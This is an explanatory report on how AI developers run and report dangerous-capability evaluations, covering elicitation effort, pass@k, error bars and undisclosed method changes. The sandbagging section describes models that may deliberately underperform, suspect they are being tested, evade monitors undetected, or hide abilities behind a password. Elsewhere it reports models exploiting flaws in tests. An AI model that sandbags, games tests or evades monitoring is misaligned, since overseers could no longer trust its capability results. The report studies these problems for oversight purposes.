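# Unreproducible and shifting evaluation methods in frontier AI risk assessments

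## How developers assess their own models and where regulators rely on the result

In a frontier AI risk assessment, a company examines one of its most capable models to judge whether the model could contribute to severe harm. Most of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could help cause such harm, like guiding a novice through producing a known pathogen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy linking the results of these tests to decisions about safeguards and release. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such policies served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

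The company that builds and sells a model also designs the tests, runs most of them, grades them and reports the results. A government agency may then act on the report, but whether it should depends on details of the testing method that are not included in a published score.

### One assessment from start to finish

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the usual procedure to four steps. The developer works out how a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks (safer exercises that stand in for the harmful ones), tries to get the model to do them, and takes protective action if the model succeeds. The developer makes many choices at each step. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, is recent and detailed enough to use as an example.

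A developer's assessment of its own model starts from a harm and a threshold, which is the level of ability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons with such potential.

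Other developers define their thresholds in similar terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release at its "High" level and even during development at its "Critical" level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold" below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Hardly any of these levels is defined by a test score, so somebody at the company has to decide what score counts as "significantly help".

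Developers also choose which checkpoint to test, a checkpoint being a version of the model saved at one point in its training. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like inability in the results, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests on several checkpoints of Mythos 5.1, including an earlier helpful-only one that produced several of the scores relevant to CB-1. A few pages earlier, it states that all the evaluations in the section used the final checkpoint. A reader who relied on that statement would attribute some of the scores to the wrong version.

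Testers give the model its tasks through a harness, the software that provides it with tools, memory and instructions. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises with human experts, participants generally worked with a helpful-only checkpoint that had web search, research tools and extra time to reason. Providing these is part of elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing time or further training to bring out a model's full ability. How much elicitation a test needs depends on which adversaries the developer is worried about. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends matching what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources.

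A person or a program then grades the work. For CB-1, Anthropic used automated tests and decided what would count as a notable result on each before it reached its conclusion.

| Automated test | Result Anthropic treats as notable | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Score above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
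| Designing DNA that evades screening by gene-synthesis firms | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All five met for 1 of 10 |

Experts also worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

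Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 abilities and applied the matching safeguards, as it had for earlier models. The exact scores hardly mattered for that decision, because a badly run test would have led to the same precautions. The CB-2 finding matters more, because Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of that level. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. As a precaution, it kept the wider restrictions on biology research that it had placed on the previous model.

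Developers decide internally how to act on their own risk assessments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model. Anthropic also uses outside testers, though it ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself.

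Developers publish their assessments in two main forms. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report appears periodically, every three to six months in Anthropic's case, and gives the company's case for how large the risks from all its models are with safeguards in place. Anthropic may redact the public version to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. Google has used a separate document for a single model, as in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

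Developers vary widely in how much they publish about their own evaluations. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the disclosures of eight developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had described their tests and scoring for biological and chemical risk. Meta had mentioned evaluations designed by experts without giving their scope or method, and the institute found no mention of such tests from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

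### What a score measures

An evaluation score depends on the model checkpoint, the harness, the amount of effort applied, the tasks and the grader. Changing any of these can change the score, so it does not describe the model alone.

In one small example, Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test with images to support the reasoning and effort settings of newer models, and it published scores from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful, which is reasonable because every score is more than double the experts' average. But if the threshold had been 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

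The choice of checkpoint can also affect the results, because removing a model's training to refuse may change how well it reasons. Anthropic notes that some of the weaknesses its experts saw, such as overconfident plans and a lack of new ideas, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version they used. The CB-2 finding rests on weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic also saw some of them in Mythos 5.1 itself, so the finding still has support, but part of the evidence for it may be an effect of using the helpful-only version.

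Chance moves a score too, even when the set-up stays the same. The tasks are only a sample of those the testers could have written, and a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formula for the standard error of a pass rate, the usual measure of this sampling error. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, then

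SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model passes 20 of 100 tasks, p is 0.2 and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12% to 28%. If the developer had set its threshold at 25%, this result would not show whether the model's true pass rate was above or below it.

The true uncertainty is often larger than the simple standard error. Questions about the same passage or scenario are not independent, and on one reading test Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommend other ways of calculating the interval. The formula fails worst when a model passes no tasks, which is the result a developer would most like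 to report. With no passes in 20 tasks, it gives a standard error of zero, implying certainty, yet a model that passes 10% of such tasks in the long run would fail all 20 about one time in eight. Many published comparisons have no error bars. The paper *evalci* (2026), on software for analysing test results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

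Adding more tasks reduces sampling error but does not correct for poor elicitation. At 10,000 tasks, a 20% pass rate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the harness lacked a tool that the model needed, the score would still be too low, despite its narrow confidence interval. This shortfall, called the elicitation gap, is the difference between the score a test produced and the score that competent further effort would have produced. No statistical formula can recover it from the results, so a regulator has to know what the testers did.

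### Why regulators rely on developers, and what they risk

Reliance here means that a regulator accepts a developer's own assessment instead of making one itself. Reliance can be partial. An agency may accept a company's finding on biological weapons but run its own tests on hacking, or accept the company's scores but dispute its conclusion.

Developers are in a practical position to assess their own models because they have the checkpoints, including helpful-only versions that the public never gets to use, and can train a model further to see what it might do if a determined user had it. The people who have just trained a new model also usually know best how to get good work out of it. The work is quick, too. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that simple comparisons with earlier models take days, and that closer testing of models near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks,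 or longer if the first findings call for it. An agency that had to obtain access, recruit virologists and build its own harness could easily finish after the model was in use.

A regulator that relies on a developer's own assessment has no direct view of the evidence. It inherits any mistakes the testers made, and the company has a commercial interest in release. Anthropic itself writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

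An assessment can wrongly place a model above or below a threshold. If a developer wrongly places a model above one, it spends money on unnecessary safeguards, which also block legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, stop some harmless cybersecurity work. But customers notice and complain when they are blocked, which gives the developer good reason to review its assessment.

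Wrongly finding that a model is below its threshold is a more serious error than wrongly finding that it is above. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, so this error removes the reason to add safeguards. The mistake may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model. The Frontier Model Forum likewise favors further testing in doubtful cases because missing a harmful ability has greater consequences than running an unnecessary test. Weak testing also tends to produce this error, since a lazy tester will often miss an ability that a model has but seldom find one that it lacks.

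The wording of a conclusion affects how much a regulator must trust the tests behind it. While still assessing Astra, which it described as an upcoming model, OpenAI reported that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyber capability because the model had performed so strongly in preliminary tests. A regulator can act on that statement with limited trust in the tests. "Below the threshold" is a much stronger claim, and it requires confidence that the testers would have found the capability if the model had it.

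### Three faults, and a different problem

Three faults can undermine confidence in a developer's assessment of its own models. First, the developer may not report how much effort went into testing, so readers cannot tell whether a model lacks an ability or the testers did too little to bring it out. Second, the developer may change its method between models without notice, in which case a difference in scores may come from the test instead of the models. Third, outsiders may be unable to replicate a result, which leaves only the developer's word to support it.

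All three concern what a reader can know about how a score was produced. A test can be free of them and still measure the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers who treat failure at a proxy task as reassuring should separately justify the assumption that a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. If the model can cause the harm another way, it can fail the test and still be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check whether their benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

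Anthropic, for example, reports growing doubt about whether results from the DNA-screening test in the table above indicate that the designed DNA would work in a living system. The automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would never produce a functioning virus. The company plans to drop the test from future system cards. An outside laboratory with the same checkpoint, prompts and grader could reproduce the score and still not know whether the virus would work.

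## How hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities

When a developer places a model below a threshold, it usually does so because its testers failed to get the model to do something dangerous. A published score seldom shows how hard they tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how testers elicited those abilities.

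### What each kind of effort does to a score

Testers can raise a model's score in six main ways: rewriting the prompt, improving the tools and harness, counting more attempts, allowing more computing time per attempt, removing the model's refusals, or training it for the task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses several of these. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. Poor elicitation can therefore lead testers to underestimate a model's abilities by a similar amount.

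A 2024 experiment separates some of these effects unusually well. Meta had published a set of hacking tests, CyberSecEval 2, and concluded from low scores that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. It had given each model a program's whole source file and asked for an input that would break the program, with no room for written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, built a harness called Naptime that let models reason and gave them a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps per attempt. They also ran Meta's original prompt many times, so their results show the effect of extra attempts without the tools. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are for tests in which the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input spill into memory the program uses for something else.

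| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher in one attempt with tools and reasoning than in twenty without them. The two smaller models gained little at first, partly because neither prompt mentioned that the task required exploiting a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts. They still thought models would have to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion was probably right at the time, but its tests were not good evidence for it.

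Harnesses still matter this much for the newest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It does not test a dangerous ability, but its makers ran the same model under two harnesses, which allows a clean comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

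The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. Under the standard harness, lowering Astra's effort from maximum to low cut its score to 17.5%. Under the other harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. A tester who had only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra needed more reasoning effort, when the problem was mostly that it lacked access to its earlier reasoning.

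OpenAI had diagnosed the problem about five weeks earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize measured Astra's gain itself. ARC Prize now publishes both results, because a shared minimal harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is the relevant one for a risk assessment, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, so an attacker with an ordinary account would have them too.

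Computing time matters more now that models can work for longer. Testers usually cap the number of turns in an attempt, or the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Until recently, raising the cap made little difference because models got stuck early. UK AISI and Irregular, a security testing company, set much higher caps on their private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

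Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In UK AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling. The samples were too small to estimate the true rates precisely, and all the tasks were about hacking. UK AISI notes that results from METR, an independent evaluator, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

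Refusals also lower a score, so developers often test helpful-only versions of their models. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies must report results from both before and after they add safety measures. The earlier results show what someone could get from the model by defeating those measures, and the later ones are closer to what an ordinary user would get.

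Training a model for the task can turn knowledge it rarely uses into reliable performance. It can also teach the model something new, in which case the score describes a slightly different model. Someone who stole a model's weights could do the same training, so a developer worried about theft has reason to try it. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it found none that reported training a model for a specific task or domain.

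### Counting repeated attempts

Many tests count a task as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds, a rule that evaluators call pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Under pass@k, a model passes a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt therefore passes about 40% of tasks when k is 10, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60. Developers have used very different values of k. The Future of Life Institute's comparison found that Anthropic reported pass@30 for hacking challenges, while OpenAI reported pass@12 for them and often pass@1 for tests of self-improvement. A model with the same 5% chance would score 79%, 46% and 5% under those three rules. For multiple-choice questions on biological risk,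 OpenAI used the consensus of 32 answers, so an occasional correct answer does not count if the model usually gives a wrong one.

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard for the model, but real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but ten attempts raise its score to only 33%, because more attempts don't help with the half it can't solve. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, its score stays at 5% however many attempts it gets.

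Glazunov and Brand's results flatten in this way. On a second group of tests, in which the model had to crash a program, Gemini 1.5 Pro with tools scored 0.22 in one attempt. The formula predicts 0.92 after ten attempts and 0.99 after twenty, but the model scored 0.51 and 0.58. Attempts can also fail together if they share a fault, such as a missing tool. If the model can carry notes from one attempt to the next, later attempts may instead do better than the formula predicts. Testers who want the success rate over ten attempts should therefore measure it directly rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

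Extra attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker who makes ten attempts can see which one crashed the program and discard the rest. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one works, so pass@10 would overstate how much the model helped. Reporting both single-attempt and repeated-attempt results partly avoids this problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on one group of hacking tasks and solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another group at least once.

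### Do companies test too weakly?

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicited their models' abilities poorly and published too little for outsiders to tell how poorly. He also accused the companies of failing to explain why their models' test results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

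On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for the newer Sonnet 3.7 was 0.24, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse but allowed that there might be a good reason for it. Outsiders couldn't determine what caused the gap, so the example supports the complaint about disclosure better than the complaint about effort.

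In another, less damaging example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The model's work had not improved. Readers who knew the scoring rule could have interpreted either figure, but the lower one would have misled readers who didn't.

Stein-Perlman called the examples cherry-picked and said that a systematic analysis was impossible with public information. This weakens the post's broader conclusion that reported abilities were substantially below true ones overall, because hand-picked cases can show that large elicitation gaps occur but not how common they are.

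One commenter on the post reported having used Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown security flaws and blamed any tester who could not do the same. Another defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests demand little long-term memory or learning on the job, so a good score exaggerates what a model can do in practice and weak elicitation matters less. The overestimate from the tests and the underestimate from weak elicitation may partly cancel, but nobody has measured either well enough to rely on that. The second commenter could not see why, on this reasoning, Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 4 possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 safe.

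Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which separately reviewed the companies' biology reports, found that Anthropic was largely justified in activating stronger precautions. This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's criticism, because a company needs only reasonable doubt to take precautions but needs thorough testing to do without them.

Some practices have improved since. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". OpenAI now gives outside testers guidance on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the Critical level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's framework, so weak elicitation no longer matters for OpenAI's own classification in that field.

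Organisations still disclose the details of their tests unevenly. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford say that the Astra card gave barely any details of OpenAI's internal test for false statements, and omitted even the number of questions. That test does not concern a dangerous capability, but the number of questions is about the least that a reader needs. UK AISI finds that some organisations report their token and turn limits for hacking tests and others do not.

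### Models that hold back

A low score can also come from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Testers can often fix weak elicitation with a better harness or a larger budget, but these may not help if the model is sandbagging. A report that doesn't distinguish the two problems may therefore recommend the wrong fix.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5 by leading the model to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove the ability. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the control samples. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't.

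Monitoring may also fail to establish whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection in adversarial tests that pushed it to evade its monitors. These tests do not show that Astra sandbags of its own accord. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company regards as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

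To test whether a technique can recover hidden abilities, researchers can deliberately hide one in a model. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes language models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can count how often a technique fails to recover it, which they can't do with an ordinary model. A model that had learned to hide an ability on its own might do so differently, so success on these models is only a minimum requirement for a technique.

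### How much effort is enough

Testers usually stop when they have matched what a realistic attacker could do. UK AISI distinguishes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. An amateur may only rephrase a question, while a well-funded team could build a custom harness and run many copies of a model together. Testing below the relevant attacker's level misses real danger, but testing far above it can also mislead. OpenAI warns that an excessive budget may make an attack on a model's safeguards look more likely or more severe than it is.

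Developers tend to accept this principle in their policies without giving figures. In its framework, one developer promises to train models for the tested capability, use several models together and scale its effort to the attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 75% on this criterion. The reviewers wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it would use for the training.

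Attackers may be able to afford an attack even if few attempts succeed. At UK AISI, an attempt with the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If attempts cost $10 each and 5% succeed, one success costs $200 on average, which almost any criminal could afford.

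Testers can also use cost per success to decide when to stop raising the token budget. It starts high because short attempts rarely succeed, then falls as the budget grows. It rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. But an attacker who needs to break into one particular bank may pay more than that, so the lowest point is a poor limit for the most serious threats.

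"Maximum effort" isn't a firm limit either, because testers can always try another prompt or build another tool. Users have sometimes found abilities in a model long after its release. In UK AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI therefore defines maximum elicitation as the strongest credible performance under a stated budget, and wants reports to call the result a lower bound if scores are still rising when the budget runs out.

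More effort can also inflate a score by giving a model more chances to find a shortcut, so a higher score is evidence of ability only after someone has read what the model did. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after its reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. In the crash tests from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's best score dropped from 0.76 to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution.

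Limiting effort is sometimes the right choice. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, set to keep results comparable across models. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate its measure. UK AISI acknowledges that the capped results understate what models can do, so they are suitable for tracking progress, but a developer could not use them to declare a model safe.

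### What a record of effort should contain

To judge a "below the threshold" finding, a regulator needs a record that the testers kept as they worked. Most of what the record should include follows from the effects described above.

| Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Staff hours, and the testers' skills | To compare the effort with a realistic attacker's |
| Attempts per task, and the counting rule | To tell a 40% success rate from a 5% rate with ten tries |
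| Tokens, turns, time and cost per attempt | To see whether a cap cut the model off |
| Harness version, tools and memory settings | To find faults like the discarded reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 |
| Model version, refusals and any extra training | To separate inability from unwillingness |
| Variants tried and discarded | To see how widely the testers searched |
| Scores at several budgets | To see whether performance was still rising |

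OpenAI recommends that outside testers report details including the harness, attempts, tokens and cost, but its list leaves out staff hours and discarded variants. UK AISI has its own researchers write up negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat them. Such write-ups would also help a regulator judge how much a result means. A failure after only one prompt means little. If testers tried fifty prompts and reported the best score on the same tasks, luck may have raised it, and they should repeat the test on fresh tasks.

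Developers can reasonably withhold part of the record from the public, since a detailed account of the methods that finally worked could help an attacker. But that risk doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator, or leaving the budget and number of attempts out of a system card.

The scores at several budgets may be the most useful entry, because they let a reader estimate how the model would score at budgets the testers did not try. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 25% and reports a score of 12% at 10 million tokens, with scores rising five points each time the token budget doubles. If that trend continued, the model would cross the threshold at about 60 million tokens. At UK AISI's prices, an attempt of that size would cost little more than $10.

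## Changes of method between one model and the next

Developers usually compare a new model's score with the previous model's. If the two are close, the existing safeguards look adequate, but that inference is sound only if the developer tested both models in the same way.

### What can change

A developer can change seven parts of an assessment between one model and the next.

| Part | Example of a change |
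|---|---|
| Tasks | Harder questions replace ones that every recent model answers |
| Grader | A stricter grader rejects answers that the old one accepted |
| Harness | The model gains or loses a tool, or its memory of earlier steps |
| Effort | The model gets ten attempts at each task instead of one |
| Checkpoint | Testers use a version saved weeks before release |
| Threshold | The pass mark moves from 25% to 30% |
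| Rule for reaching a conclusion | The developer averages several tests instead of acting on the worst result |

A change to the threshold or the rule does not alter any score, so a reader who compares scores will not notice it. Anthropic changed the rule when it moved from tests to a staff survey to judge whether models can automate AI research.

Even a rule that looks like a statistical detail can change the result a great deal. METR summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. In a check of its own statistics, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate fell to 9 hours when METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, although that could only improve the model's record. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened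 the fitted curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the estimate to about 7 hours. A developer with a 10-hour threshold could have placed this model above or below it without running the model again.

### How a change can hide a rise in ability

Suppose a developer has set a threshold of 30% on a hacking test, and its old model scores 20%. The developer then changes the method, and its new model scores 22%. Readers see a rise of two points and a model well below the threshold.

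To find out how the change affected the results, the developer needs bridging runs, which test the same model under both the old and new methods. Suppose these runs fill in the other two cells of this table.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | **20%** (published) | 10% (bridging run) |
| New model | 33% (bridging run) | **22%** (published) |

The new method is much harder. The new model scores 33% under the old method, which crosses the threshold the developer set for that method.

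The headline rise of two points is the sum of a model effect and a method effect. If we change the model first and then the method, the split is

22 − 20 = (33 − 20) + (22 − 33) = 13 − 11

If we change the method first, it is

22 − 20 = (22 − 10) + (10 − 20) = 12 − 10

So the new model scores 12 or 13 points higher than the old one under the same method, and the new method lowers scores by 10 or 11 points. Each effect has two values because the new method lowers the new model's score slightly more than the old model's. An analyst who wants a single figure for each effect can average the two values, which gives 12.5 points for the model and −10.5 for the method.

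The developer could keep the new method if it also lowered the threshold. If the method takes 10 or 11 points off any score, the equivalent threshold is 20% or 19%. If it instead reduces scores proportionally, by half as with the old model or by a third as with the new one, the equivalent is 15% or 20%. The new model's score of 22% is above all of these thresholds.

Which bridging run is more useful depends on why the method changed. Testing the new model by the old method shows directly whether it crosses the existing threshold, but this won't work if the old answers have leaked or if the new model would get nearly everything right. In either case, the developer should test the old model by the new method and set a new threshold. In the example, that run alone would have been enough to raise concern. The old model scores 10 points lower by the new method, and if the change affects both models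 equally, adding 10 points to the new model's 22% gives 32%.

Bridging runs have sampling error too. With 100 independent tasks, the 95% interval around 33% runs from about 24% to 42%, so the developer could not be sure that the model had crossed the threshold. With 1,000 tasks, the interval starts just above 30%. But even the 100-task run would have shown that nobody could honestly describe the model as well below the threshold.

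Press coverage of GPT-6 Astra widely repeated a comparison between scores obtained with different harnesses. Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that Astra had used OpenAI's harness and Sol the standard one. With the standard harness, Astra scored only 62.7%. If we change the model first and then the harness, the model accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point gap and the harness for 37.

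Splitting the gap in the other order requires Sol's score on the same games with OpenAI's harness. On a different set, the public games, OpenAI found that its harness settings added 25 points to Sol's score. If the gain were similar on the leaderboard games, the model would account for about 67 points of the gap. Either way, most of the improvement came from the model. The example also shows that a harness can help one model more than another, so a developer can't measure its effect once and apply the same correction to every later model.

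### Good reasons and convenient ones

Developers often have to change their tests. Tests become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results can no longer be used to tell them apart or rule out dangerous capabilities. Answers leak into training data, and graders have bugs. A developer that kept using a test with any of these problems would compare its models consistently but learn little about them.

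A change of method is convenient if the developer made it because it improves the result. Outsiders can't observe the motive, but they can ask when the developer decided on the change. If it settled on the new method before testing the new model, it could not have chosen the method for that model's score. Outsiders can also ask whether the developer applied the change to both models, and whether it gave evidence for its stated reason, such as test answers that a model reproduced from memory.

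Changes can each be justified and still produce an unfair result. Suppose a test has ten bugs, five that raise a model's score and five that lower it. A team that gets an alarmingly high score looks for errors, fixes the five that raised it, and stops when the score looks reasonable. Every fix was correct, but the final score is too low because the other five bugs remain. Teams can avoid this by searching just as hard for errors when they like the score.

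If a developer changes its method without disclosing the change, a reader who sees a score of 20% for one model and 22% for the next is equally misled whether the developer was replacing leaked questions or trying to stay under the threshold. A developer that announces a change in its own favor at least lets readers discount the result. The most useful notice includes what changed, the reason, and the result of a bridging run, in which the same model is tested with both methods. A register of changes could hold such notices.

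A change of method needs a bridging run only if it is material, meaning that it could alter the conclusion drawn from the test. Anthropic's update to its image-based virology test didn't need one because it left every score far above the experts' average. The ten-point loss in the worked example is material because the new model was within ten points of the threshold.

### Revised scores on the GPT-6 Astra launch page

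OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September 2026 with a launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that compared the model with its predecessor and its rivals. The company withdrew the page and later republished it. Forlini compared the Internet Archive's copies of the page and found that several scores had changed without explanation.

| Score on the launch page | First archived copy | Later that afternoon | Next day |
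|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Hacking (OpenAI's version of ExploitBench), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4), Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4), Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the figures would be "our best estimate of available model performance". It said the reasons for the withdrawal were unrelated to the scores, but that it could not disclose them. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because set-ups often change in the last days before a launch. Chen wanted companies to report what had changed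 whenever they revised a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers, pointed instead to the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get the best number.

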